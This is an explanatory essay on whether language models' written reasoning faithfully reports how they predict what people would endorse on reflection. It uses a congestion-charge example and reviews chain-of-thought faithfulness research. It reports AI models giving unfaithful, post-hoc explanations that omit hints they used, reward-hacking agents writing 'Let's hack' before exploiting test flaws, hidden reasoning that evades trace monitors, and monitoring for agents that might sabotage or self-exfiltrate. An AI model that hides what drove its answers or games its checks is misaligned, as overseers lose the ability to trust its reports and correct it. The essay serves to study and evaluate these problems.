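# Faithfulness of stated reasoning when language models explain what people would endorse

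## What it means to predict and explain reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is what a person would approve of with better information, more time and careful thought. Anyone can ask a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) to predict this for one person or a whole public, and the model will usually give reasons for its prediction. Those reasons are its *stated explanation*, whether they come before or after the answer. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the prediction, regardless of how well it reads.

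Nobody seems to have tested faithfulness directly on predictions of reflective endorsement. The evidence comes from related tasks (quiz questions, hiring decisions, moral judgements and simulated deliberation) and applies only partly.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has followed his request without helping him, since Fred wanted the box with the diamond and chose A only because he was wrong about where it was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition.

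Yudkowsky was looking for a goal to give a future AI far more capable than its makers. He proposed that it act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together, but only where those wishes agree. Any such plan needs a procedure that takes in facts about a person and estimates the person's volition. Yudkowsky warned that calling the output a person's volition does not guarantee that it is. For example, one could imagine replacing a hypothetical person, Fred, with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

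Philosophers had separately developed a similar idea. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defines what is good for a person through a better-informed version of that person. A+ is an actual individual, A, with complete information about A's body, mind, circumstances and history, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. What A+ wants for himself would be no use, because A may badly need information that A+ already has and so does not want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk and does not know he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus knows this, sees that milk would make things worse, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

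Railton adds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his condition, not because of Lonnie-Plus's verdict. The same facts also explain that verdict. So when someone predicts what a person would endorse on reflection, the predicted verdict and the reason given for it can each be wrong separately. For example, someone could correctly predict that an informed Lonnie would turn down the milk, but wrongly say that he would do so because he had learned its price.

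Today, interest in such predictions is often more practical. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes proposals to have language models predict how individuals would rate draft statements of a group's position, based on what those individuals have said before. Other proposals would simulate whole citizens' assemblies and use the outcomes to align powerful AI systems with human values. Revel and Pénigaud want such output to inform public discussion but never to bind it. Philosophers dispute how much authority idealized wants should have over actual ones.

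### Mild idealization and deep extrapolation

Telling Fred where the diamond is changes him very little. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers, and asks him what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. The different people he might become through that education would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them.

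A *mild idealization* is a small, testable improvement on someone's present judgement, such as giving them missing facts or a weekend of discussion. A *deep extrapolation* is a prediction of what people would endorse after changes so large that no one can run the process and check. Yudkowsky has a related scale, which he calls distance, that measures how hard the result is to explain. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained the conclusion. At medium distance, agreement would take extended education and argument, and at long distance, the present-day person would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Distance doesn't fully determine whether anyone can check the result, since a researcher could give extended education to twenty volunteers but not to a nation. Checkability seems more useful for deciding how far to trust a prediction, because it determines whether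 a model can have a *track record*, a count of how often its past predictions matched what people turned out to judge.

Railton, in a note, sketches an argument that success at predicting the results of mild idealizations might justify trust in predictions about deep ones. People do seem to have fairly definite ideas of how someone's desires would change if the person learned one more fact, and a large change in belief can come about as a series of small ones. If the order of the steps makes no difference in the end, whatever supports the predictions about small steps might support an extrapolation all the way to A+. Railton rightly calls this a big "if". People who hear the case for a policy a month before the case against it may well reach a different view than people who hear the two in reverse order. Errors also accumulate. If a predictor is right 95 per cent of the time at each step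 and its errors are independent, it will get through twenty steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time.

### Deliberative polling

The best-known way to observe a mild idealization is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first survey a random, representative sample of the public on a set of issues. They then send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. In small groups with trained moderators, the participants discuss the issues and work out questions for competing experts and political leaders to answer. At the end, the participants take the original survey again. The website openDemocracy describes a version with three questionnaires, given at the initial interview, on arrival and at the close, the last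 of which repeats everything in the other two.

Fishkin and his colleagues have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, sometimes with large effects. In South Korea in 2011, the share who thought unification would benefit the country rose from 48 to 73 per cent. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes an online form, in which five to twelve people meet in a virtual room and an automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds.

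People change their opinions for many reasons, so counting the changes in a deliberative poll as improvements needs a justification. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) justifies this by the process. It argues that participants learn things, meet people who disagree with them and, if they change their minds, do so mostly by recognising reasons that they themselves endorse. This argument doesn't require deciding beforehand which way opinion ought to move. It defends the procedure in general, but does not show that every shift in every poll came about in this way.

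Part of the shift may have nothing to do with deliberation. In two of the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, the organisers randomly assigned some people to a control group that answered both surveys but received no briefing and had no discussion. Opinions in the control groups also changed, and generally moved closer together. Attributing the whole difference between the first and last surveys to reflection therefore overstates its effect. Railton had noticed the general problem that giving people the information needed to find out what they would want may change the wants being measured.

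A deliberative poll is useful for testing a language model because the model can make its prediction before the weekend, and the result is available for comparison on Sunday evening. Only the sample deliberates, so the result for the wider public remains hypothetical and depends, as Revel and Pénigaud note, on the sample representing that public faithfully. Participants also choose among options that somebody else wrote. Goyal and colleagues point out that opinion can end up equally spread out whether everyone shifted in the same direction or people swapped positions, so a model could predict the closing percentages exactly and still be wrong about many individuals. The opening and closing percentages also don't record why anyone changed their opinion, which is what a stated explanation is meant to give.

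### How a model writes its reasons

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. This is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The model produces it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A trace made up of tokens c₁ to cₙ, written in reply to a question x, therefore has the probability

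P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | x, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe chain-of-thought reasoning in two steps. The model M draws a trace c from M(· | x), then draws an answer y from M(· | x, c).

In the second step, the network produces the answer from both the trace and the question, x. Features of the question that the trace leaves out can therefore still affect the answer directly, and the answer need not depend on the written reasons.

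A model's answer sometimes does depend on the reasoning it writes out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Once the model has written down the hypotenuse, 13 cm, later steps can use it to reach the perimeter, 30 cm. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls reasoning used in this way "CoT-as-computation" and contrasts it with *post-hoc rationalization*, reasoning composed to support an answer that was already fixed. A yes-or-no prediction about a public may not need any written intermediate result, so the triangle is probably a poor guide to such predictions.

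Even a reasoning trace that helps produce the answer leaves out most of the computation. Each token comes from a pass through many layers of the network, and *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the computation as internal states that change from layer to layer and from one generation step to the next. The reader sees only one token per step. Zaman and Srivastava call the trace a lossy compression, since many parallel processes have to be expressed as a single sequence of words.

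Training does not obviously make the stated reasoning more accurate either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that people evaluate chain of thought by the answer it leads to. A trace that helps the model get more answers right counts as successful, whether or not it describes how the model reached them. The paper also repeats an earlier warning that people treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

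In one small case, researchers could examine both a model's explanation and its computation. Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that did calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, so a reader checking the sum would find nothing wrong with the explanation, but it leaves out the lookup.

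### Faithful, plausible and complete

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds.

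Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why asking readers to judge an explanation can't establish that it is faithful. They imagine a system that is meant to highlight the input words that mattered to the model. Instead, it highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, since anyone who could see whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

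They also expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, because every explanation approximates and loses something. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks or kinds of input. On that view, a model's explanations might be faithful enough to use for questions about local transport but not for questions about religion, and researchers would have to test both.

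An explanation is *complete* if it names every factor that had a material effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues make completeness one of four conditions for faithfulness. The others are that the written steps make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, and that the reasoning follows sound standards, though they soften this last condition because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Completeness, for them, requires naming the causally important factors, not describing every internal operation. They count the omission of the lookup table in the addition example as a failure of completeness. Zaman and Srivastava argue that completeness and faithfulness should be kept separate, because an explanation that leaves something out may still be faithful in what it includes. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but we need separate terms to describe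 an explanation that is accurate in what it includes but omits the factor that decided the answer.

### The model's reasons and people's reasons

In the usual test of faithfulness, a model answers a question and explains its own answer. When a model predicts what people would endorse on reflection, its explanation gives *people's reasons*, the considerations that would move them. Faithfulness still concerns *the model's reasons*, the factors that caused it to make the prediction.

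Suppose a town is considering charging drivers £5 a day to enter its centre. The council gives a language model the residents' ages, incomes, car ownership and past votes, along with some comments from a public meeting, and asks whether most residents would endorse the charge after a weekend of balanced briefing and discussion. The model predicts that they would, citing clean air and fairness, since the drivers who cause the congestion would pay for it.

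Suppose the council holds the weekend and the residents come to support the charge, largely because of the air, but the model based its prediction entirely on their ages and incomes. The explanation then describes the residents correctly but misreports how the model reached its prediction. Alternatively, considerations of fairness and clean air might have driven the prediction inside the network, as the explanation says, while the residents turn out to care mostly about getting the buses through on time. Readers will struggle to notice the first failure, because the natural way to check the explanation is to ask whether fairness and clean air would sway their neighbours, which doesn't test what drove the model's prediction.

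At least four processes could have produced the same text.

| Process | What the prediction rests on | A change that should alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the considerations | An estimate of how much fairness and clean air would count with these residents, against cost and inconvenience | Comments showing that these residents care little about air quality |
| Reading off demographics | A resemblance between the residents and groups that tend to favour such charges | Different ages or incomes, with the residents' comments left as they are |
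| Projecting the model's own opinion | The answer the model gives when someone asks for its own view of the charge | A shift in that view, with the residents left as they are |
| Following the wording | Phrases in the question, such as "clean-air charge" rather than "driving tax" | A rewording that keeps the policy the same |

The last column suggests how to tell them apart. A researcher can build a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in one factor, and see whether that factor changes the answer. A single prediction is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Even if that holds over all possible inputs, two models can both answer yes about one town for different reasons. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues compared the opinion shifts that follow conversations with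 chatbots to those that follow deliberative polls, and they caution that shifts in the same direction do not imply the same mechanism.

A real model may well combine the four. If its prediction depended partly on fairness and partly on the phrase "clean-air charge", an explanation that cites only fairness is incomplete, and a council that trusted it could get a different prediction just by renaming the scheme. Predicting from demographics can be a reasonable method. "Towns with residents like these usually come round" would be a faithful explanation of such a prediction, and perhaps a useful one, though it contains none of the residents' reasons.

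Projection is the hardest to separate from honest weighing. Fairness and clean air may also be the reasons for the model's own opinion of congestion charges, in which case a test showing that these considerations caused the prediction would not distinguish the two. Telling the model that the town's air is already clean would not distinguish them either, because that should make the charge less attractive in both cases. A fact about the residents' values alone should distinguish them, such as comments from the public meeting showing that most residents think it unfair to charge people who cannot afford to live near the centre. The model's prediction should fall if it is estimating what these residents would come to think, but hardly move if it is projecting its own opinion.

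## Four views of what the explanation is worth

A council that asks a model about its congestion charge will read the model's reasons before anyone tests them with counterfactual pairs, and that test may never happen. Researchers disagree about how readers should treat such reasons. Some treat the reasoning trace as usable evidence of how the model made its prediction. Others think that models have learned what a justification looks like, and that the trace explains nothing. The council could also ignore the reasons and check how often the model has been right before. Or it could judge the reasons as it would a letter from a resident, regardless of where they came from.

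Published work on the dispute over traces concerns mathematics, planning puzzles and software agents that might misbehave, so applying its arguments to what people would endorse on reflection is an inference. Nobody seems to have argued at length for judging predictions of endorsement purely by track record, or for treating their explanations purely as arguments, so the case for each of those positions draws on related work. The positions also overlap, since anyone who thinks that traces explain nothing has more reason to judge predictions by their track record.

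### The trace as evidence

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the main case for reading traces. These roughly forty researchers, many at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, hope to catch AI systems that intend to misbehave by having a second program read the traces and flag anything suspicious. Their argument starts from how information moves through the network.

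Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which each layer works on the output of the layers below it, for the current token and the ones before. Information moves only upward through the layers, except that each token the model writes is fed back in at the bottom. Counting one step per layer, a network with L layers can carry out at most L steps that each depend on the previous one without writing anything, and roughly n × L if it writes n tokens. Qwen 3-4B, the small model that *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* examines, has 36 layers. On a task with several hundred dependent steps, it would have to write some intermediate results in its text.

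The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, calls the written text a bottleneck. Researchers have built models that write a row of dots before answering, and the dots help when the models are specially trained to use them. But the dots carry no information, so they let the model do more work in parallel, but not carry out a longer chain of steps.

People may still be unable to read what passes through the bottleneck. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use words with private meanings that nobody can decode. They think current models mostly don't, because those models learned from human writing to use language much as people do. They call the result the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks the model must use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand the trace. Applied to the council's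 question, the argument goes like this:

1. If a task takes more dependent steps than the network can do in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results into its trace and use them.
2. Models that learned from human text write those results, by default, in words that people can understand.
3. A readable record of part of a computation is evidence about that computation, even if other parts are missing.
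4. Predicting what residents would endorse after reflection takes that many steps.
5. So the trace is evidence of how the model made its prediction.

Korbak and colleagues defend versions of the first three claims for agents that might sabotage a project or copy themselves without permission. The fourth claim is the inference, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

The claim about partial records seems right. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, recommends reading a trace as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. Someone's scribbled sums reveal a good deal about how they did their taxes, even if they did some of the work in their head. METR reports that when a model could not use a clue without writing out the steps, its trace almost always showed them. Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment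 on 11 models and found unfaithful use of hints mostly where the hints were simple. As nostalgebraist points out, people leave factors out of their explanations too, and we don't usually conclude that asking them is useless.

Some versions of the council's question might well need written steps. Suppose the model divides the residents into people who commute by car (40 per cent), people without cars (35 per cent) and everyone else (25 per cent). It estimates that 30, 80 and 48 per cent of these groups would support the charge after the weekend, which gives 12 + 28 + 12 = 52 per cent of all residents. The total is close to half and a model could easily get it wrong without writing anything down, so the model probably relies on the written figures. If a researcher changed the 80 to 60 in the trace, the total would drop to 45 per cent and the prediction ought to change. But this trace shows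 only the arithmetic, not where the three estimates came from. Those estimates contain the whole judgement about how residents would respond to reasons, and the network might have produced each of them in one pass.

A model can also answer, without doing any arithmetic, that towns like this usually end up agreeing. Predicting reflective endorsement is difficult because nobody has much evidence about what these residents would come to think. Unlike a long chain of steps, this lack of evidence doesn't force the model to write anything. So the argument from tasks that need written steps probably doesn't apply to most predictions of endorsement, or applies only to the bookkeeping.

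Another reason Korbak and colleagues give for reading traces is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to. Agents have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer without directly grading the trace, so the trace can contain things that would lose reward in the answer. If this carries over, the council should read the trace before the answer rather than the tidy paragraph after it. A phrase like "mostly retired, so probably against" could appear in the trace of a model whose final answer mentions only fairness.

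Korbak and colleagues warn that this tendency is not robust in general. The council would learn a lot from finding such a phrase but little from not finding one, because the network can make the same inference without writing it down. Developers could also accidentally make traces reflect the computation less well by training the model to write shorter traces, follow a certain style or avoid offensive content. This is a particular worry for predictions about people, because a rater is likely to object to a sentence that infers someone's opinions from their age, religion or income. The model might then learn to omit such sentences while still making the inferences.

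A trace can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. nostalgebraist describes how a single process in the network could produce both, much as someone may see the answer to an easy question at once and then correctly describe how they knew. A model could estimate how much the residents care about clean air, predict from that that they would support the charge, and cite clean air as the reason, without using the written sentence for anything. A reader couldn't tell from the text whether the model had done this or made up the justification.

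### The trace as a learned style

Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read models' reasoning traces because models learned how to use words from human writing. Models also learned what human explanations sound like, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the traces' resemblance to those explanations misleads people. They describe a common way of training reasoning models in which a program checks the answers to problems, and developers adjust the model to make sequences with correct answers more likely, whether or not the trace makes sense.

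One of their examples is "aha", which DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes wrote in the middle of a trace and which its developers presented as a moment of insight. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the only change for R1 is one more token in the text. This slightly overstates the case, since something in the preceding computation must have made "aha" likely. But they are right that the word alone doesn't show what that was.

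Kambhampati and colleagues also discuss R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1 that mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek trained it further on readable English traces for the benefit of readers. Kambhampati and colleagues report that its answers became less accurate, while nobody measured any gain in the validity of the traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from small models that learned to solve mazes about as well from traces that belonged to other mazes as from the correct ones. This shows that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but large models may still use the meaning of a trace when it makes sense. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly ask whether the trace leads logically to the answer, which is a different question from whether it helped cause the answer.

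Barez and colleagues reach a milder conclusion from the structure of the network. A model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the result, recognise 24 from the eight times table and calculate the quotient, all at once. A written explanation usually presents one of these routes as the only one. Barez and colleagues therefore expect traces to leave out factors that influenced the answer. They found that 244 of 1,000 papers on chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting models, and they think this trust is premature. But they still value traces for communication, and they would trust a trace more if tests showed that its steps affect the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues want people to stop reading traces as explanations altogether.

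What training rewards strengthens the sceptical case. Developers commonly have people rate a model's responses, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to get high predicted ratings. Korbak and colleagues concede that when an ordinary model writes out its reasoning on request, this text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. They add that pressure on a reasoning model's final answers could also affect its reasoning traces, because largely the same network produces both.

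Suppose a rater sees the question x, the reasons c and the prediction y, and gives the reward R(x, c, y). This formula doesn't include the model's internal computation. If one model weighed the residents' concerns and another looked only at their ages, they would earn the same reward for writing the same text, so the reward cannot directly favour the faithful one.

In mathematics, the answer at least limits which reasons will do. There are few sensible ways to work out the perimeter of a right triangle. A model that predicts support for a congestion charge can cite clean air, safer streets, faster buses or fairness. A model that predicts opposition can cite local shops, freedom of movement or, once again, fairness. Most readers would accept any of these. The full argument, which combines points from several authors and applies them to endorsement, is this:

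1. Raters and answer-checkers reward what a model writes, without comparing it to the computation that produced the prediction.
2. Models have learned from human writing what a good reason looks like.
3. Moral and political language offers several acceptable reasons for almost any verdict.
4. A model can therefore write an acceptable reason for its prediction, whatever produced the prediction.
5. If the model would have written much the same reason in any case, the reason is no evidence of what produced the prediction, and readers should not count it as an explanation.

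The weak point is the step from what a model *can* write to what it *would* write. Suppose the council thinks it equally likely that the model weighed the residents' concerns and that it inferred the answer from their demographics. Suppose also that a model cites clean air and fairness 90 per cent of the time if it weighs concerns, and 80 per cent of the time if it relies on demographics. By Bayes' rule, reading those reasons should raise the council's confidence that the model weighed the concerns from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent, so the reasons are very weak evidence. But if a model that relies on demographics would usually mention them, and would cite only clean air and fairness 30 per cent of the time, the same text should raise the council's confidence to 75 per cent.

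Much of the disagreement about traces can be understood as being about that 80 or 30. The incentive argument makes a high figure plausible but doesn't establish it. nostalgebraist expects models to conceal their reasoning only if something in training pushes them to, and thinks the usefulness of reasoning in words pushes the other way. That pressure is strong in a long calculation but probably weak in a prediction the model could make without writing anything. Zaman and Srivastava would still count the mention of clean air as faithful, but if clean air had a small effect and demographics a large one, the council has learned only the less important factor.

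Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual traces of their main models, and that users typically see a summary instead. The argument about working memory applies to the tokens that the network reads back in, not to a summary written for the user. A council that relies on a commercial service may therefore have only the kind of text for which the sceptical case is strongest.

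### Only the track record matters

A council could decide whether to trust a language model from its track record and skip the explanation. Customs officers trust sniffer dogs on this basis. The dogs give no reasons, but they have found drugs in suitcases that officers then opened, and have mostly ignored suitcases that contained none.

Kambhampati and colleagues come close to this position when they recommend basing trust in an answer on checking it. Several of them had already proposed something similar for planning problems in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), where a language model suggests plans and separate programs, or people, check them. They had found that models did much worse when researchers renamed the actions and objects in a problem, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. They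 took this as a sign that the models were retrieving approximate plans, not working them out. The paper's success rates come from GPT-4-generation models and are out of date, but the proposal to check the output doesn't depend on them.

For the council, checking a prediction means holding the weekend of discussion. If it did this every time it would have no use for the model, so it has to rely on checks from earlier occasions. This is also the attraction of treating reflective endorsement as something to forecast: people can score forecasts, while a philosophical account of ideal reflection gives them nothing to score. The argument is:

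1. The council wants to know what residents would endorse, and the model's method matters to it only as a clue to whether the prediction is right.
2. A track record on similar questions measures how often the model is right, and nobody needs to understand the model to compile one.
3. An explanation is a poor substitute, because a model can faithfully report a bad method or misreport a good one.
4. So once the council has a long enough record on similar questions, it doesn't need the explanation.

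A long enough record is hard to get. If a model has correctly predicted the majority view in 18 deliberative polls out of 20, its observed accuracy is 90 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. Even a perfect score over 150 polls, roughly the number that Fishkin and his colleagues have held, would be compatible with an error rate of 2 per cent. Most of those polls are unsuitable anyway, because a model may have seen the published results in training. The council should also compare the model's record with that of a simple rule. If participants endorse the proposal in 17 polls out of 20, a model that always answers yes will be right 85 per cent of the time.

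The more basic problem is deciding which questions count as similar. Suppose a model's track record comes from towns where older residents opposed new charges and younger ones supported them. If the model bases its predictions on residents' ages, it may fail in a town where the young commute by car and the old take the bus, and if it relies on the wording, it may fail when the council renames the scheme. The track record doesn't show which of these changes matters. To find out, the council needs either a record that includes such towns and wordings, or some knowledge of how the model makes its predictions, which a faithful explanation would supply.

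*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) imagines a program called Caredecider, which estimates whether a patient who can no longer speak for herself would want life-sustaining treatment. In the example, the patient is in a coma with little chance of recovery. She had described herself as strongly religious when she set up her profile, and 97 per cent of the other patients in the database who described themselves that way wanted treatment whatever the circumstances. The program infers that she would want it too. The paper presents this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation, and warns that such a program might misrepresent a patient's wishes or make decisions that she had never considered.

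An explanation can be useful in an individual case even when the program has a long and excellent record. Someone who cares only about track records might be content with 97 per cent accuracy, which is probably better than many relatives would do. But if the program makes the same inference for every such patient, it will be wrong about 3 per cent of them, and no one can tell from its record which patients those are. Suppose the doctor tells a patient's daughter that the prediction rests on her mother's religion. She might reply that her mother was devout but had always said she would refuse a feeding tube. The explanation contains none of the mother's reasons, but because it is faithful, it helps the daughter correct the prediction. If the program had given a moving but invented account of the sanctity of life, she would have argued against reasoning the program hadn't used.

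A view that accepts only track records cannot assess deep extrapolation, such as predictions of what humankind would want after centuries of moral growth, because such predictions can have no track record. Kambhampati and colleagues remarked in 2024 that people easily mistake a model's general knowledge about planning for a workable plan when no one intends to carry it out, as with an abstract "wedding plan". Predictions about the result of centuries of moral growth also go untested. Someone who holds this view should give them no weight, unless Railton's argument from small steps to large ones can be made to succeed.

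### The explanation as an argument

Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can check it against the patient's symptoms and test results and may find that it fits. They report that some researchers consider such an explanation good enough. They object that it encourages too much trust where the stakes are high, and can hide biases that would show up only in the actual computation.

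The position is easier to defend for a public decision than for a diagnosis. If an anonymous letter to the council contains a good point about air quality, the councillors can look up the figures without knowing who wrote it or why. They could read the model's explanation in the same way:

1. Whether a consideration supports the charge depends on whether it is true and relevant, and not on how anyone came to mention it.
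2. Residents can often check both of these with evidence that doesn't come from the model.
3. If they check a consideration and it changes their minds, their new judgement rests on the consideration and not on the model's authority.
4. So the model's reasons can improve the residents' judgement whether or not those reasons produced the prediction.

This fits Railton's account of Lonnie, whose dehydration is a reason to drink clear fluids whether or not anyone notices it. It also fits Hewitt and colleagues' defence of deliberative polls.

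Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, come nearest to recommending this use of language models. They had models play Korean citizens and debate policy questions, and found that the simulated citizens gave varied reasons for both sides even though their opinions did not match those of real Koreans. They suggest that such debates may be better for bringing out arguments than for standing in for a public, and that the two uses call for different kinds of validation. Using the debates as a stand-in requires comparing the simulated opinions with the population's, while using them as a source of arguments presumably requires checking that the arguments are relevant, varied and sound. Jang and colleagues don't claim that how an argument was produced never matters.

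A drawback of this position is that it changes the question. The council asked whether residents would endorse the charge, which depends only partly on the charge's merits. A councillor might find the argument about clean air excellent and be the only person in town it persuades. Judged on its merits, the explanation contributes to the debate over the policy but gives the council no reason to believe the prediction. It seems sensible for the council to put the argument in the briefing materials and see what happens at the weekend. If residents then endorse the charge because of the argument, the model has helped to bring about the outcome it predicted. This need not trouble the council, but it makes the prediction weaker evidence of how well the model predicts.

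Causal history also matters for judging the selection of arguments, even when it doesn't matter for judging any one of them. Suppose there are ten sound considerations about the charge, five on each side, and the model gives only the five in favour because it is projecting its own opinion. A resident who checks all five will find them sound and still come away with a lopsided view. Asking the model for the best case on both sides would help, as would having opponents of the charge look for omissions. Organisers of deliberative polls do something similar when they balance their briefing materials. But a resident who reads a single explanation has no such protection, and would benefit from knowing what determined the selection.

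Residents also cannot easily check some claims. "Most people at the public meeting were worried about their children's asthma" is an argument only if it is true. A resident who wasn't there is relying on the model's report, so it makes sense to ask how the model arrived at it. This problem is much worse for conclusions at a long distance, in Yudkowsky's sense. The hunter-gatherer Fred, for example, could only take an argument about the code of a friendly AI on trust.

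### Where the views part

These positions part on four questions, and evidence on each of them would move some people more than others.

1. *Do models name the factors that move their answers?* If a researcher changes something that demonstrably affects the answer, and the model rarely mentions it, then the figure in the council's calculation is closer to 80 than to 30 and the trace is poor evidence. People who treat explanations as arguments should care about the result too, since a factor that nobody mentions may have determined which arguments they get to see.

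2. *Does the model settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning?* If it does, the written steps cannot have been the working memory for that answer, and the strongest argument for relying on the trace doesn't apply. The trace could still be an accurate report of an earlier computation, but someone would have to show this in another way.

3. *Do the reasons that a model attributes to people drive its prediction?* A model might openly report every hint in a quiz and still predict a town's opinion from its own view of congestion charges. The answer also matters to anyone who relies on track records, because it affects which towns and which policies count as similar to the ones in the record.

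4. *What could a faithful explanation certify?* Caredecider's explanation is faithful and contains nothing that the patient herself would offer as a reason. People who rely on track records would ask whether such explanations help anyone to find the cases in which the model is wrong. For deep extrapolation, where there will never be a record, it is unclear whether even a completely faithful explanation would justify believing the prediction.

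## Do models name the factors that move their answers?

To tell whether a model has left out an influence, researchers must know what influenced it, and the easiest way to know is to add the influence themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 put cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and other researchers have since repeated the experiment.

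### The planted-hint test

Young's version of the test has four steps:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer picked at random.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

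The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Some hints are statements that a Stanford professor favours the target answer, that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, that an automated grader expects it, or that it comes from a stolen answer key. Another kind puts the answer in what looks like the question's metadata. The last kind adds no text and reorders the options so that the target always comes first.

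The third step can go wrong because a model that is unsure may change its answer between two runs by chance, and with three other options, about a third of those changes will be to the hinted one. After correcting for this, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and R1 39 per cent. When they trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

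These are quiz questions with known answers, and the hints have nothing to do with the subject. A council asking about its congestion charge would worry more about influences that come with the question, such as the residents' ages or the name of the scheme. The test shows that a model can use something in its prompt and write a plausible argument that leaves it out, but not how often this happens with other kinds of influence.

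### What the replications changed

The original rates have not held up well as general estimates. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were almost unrelated to model size. R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judge applied a broader standard.

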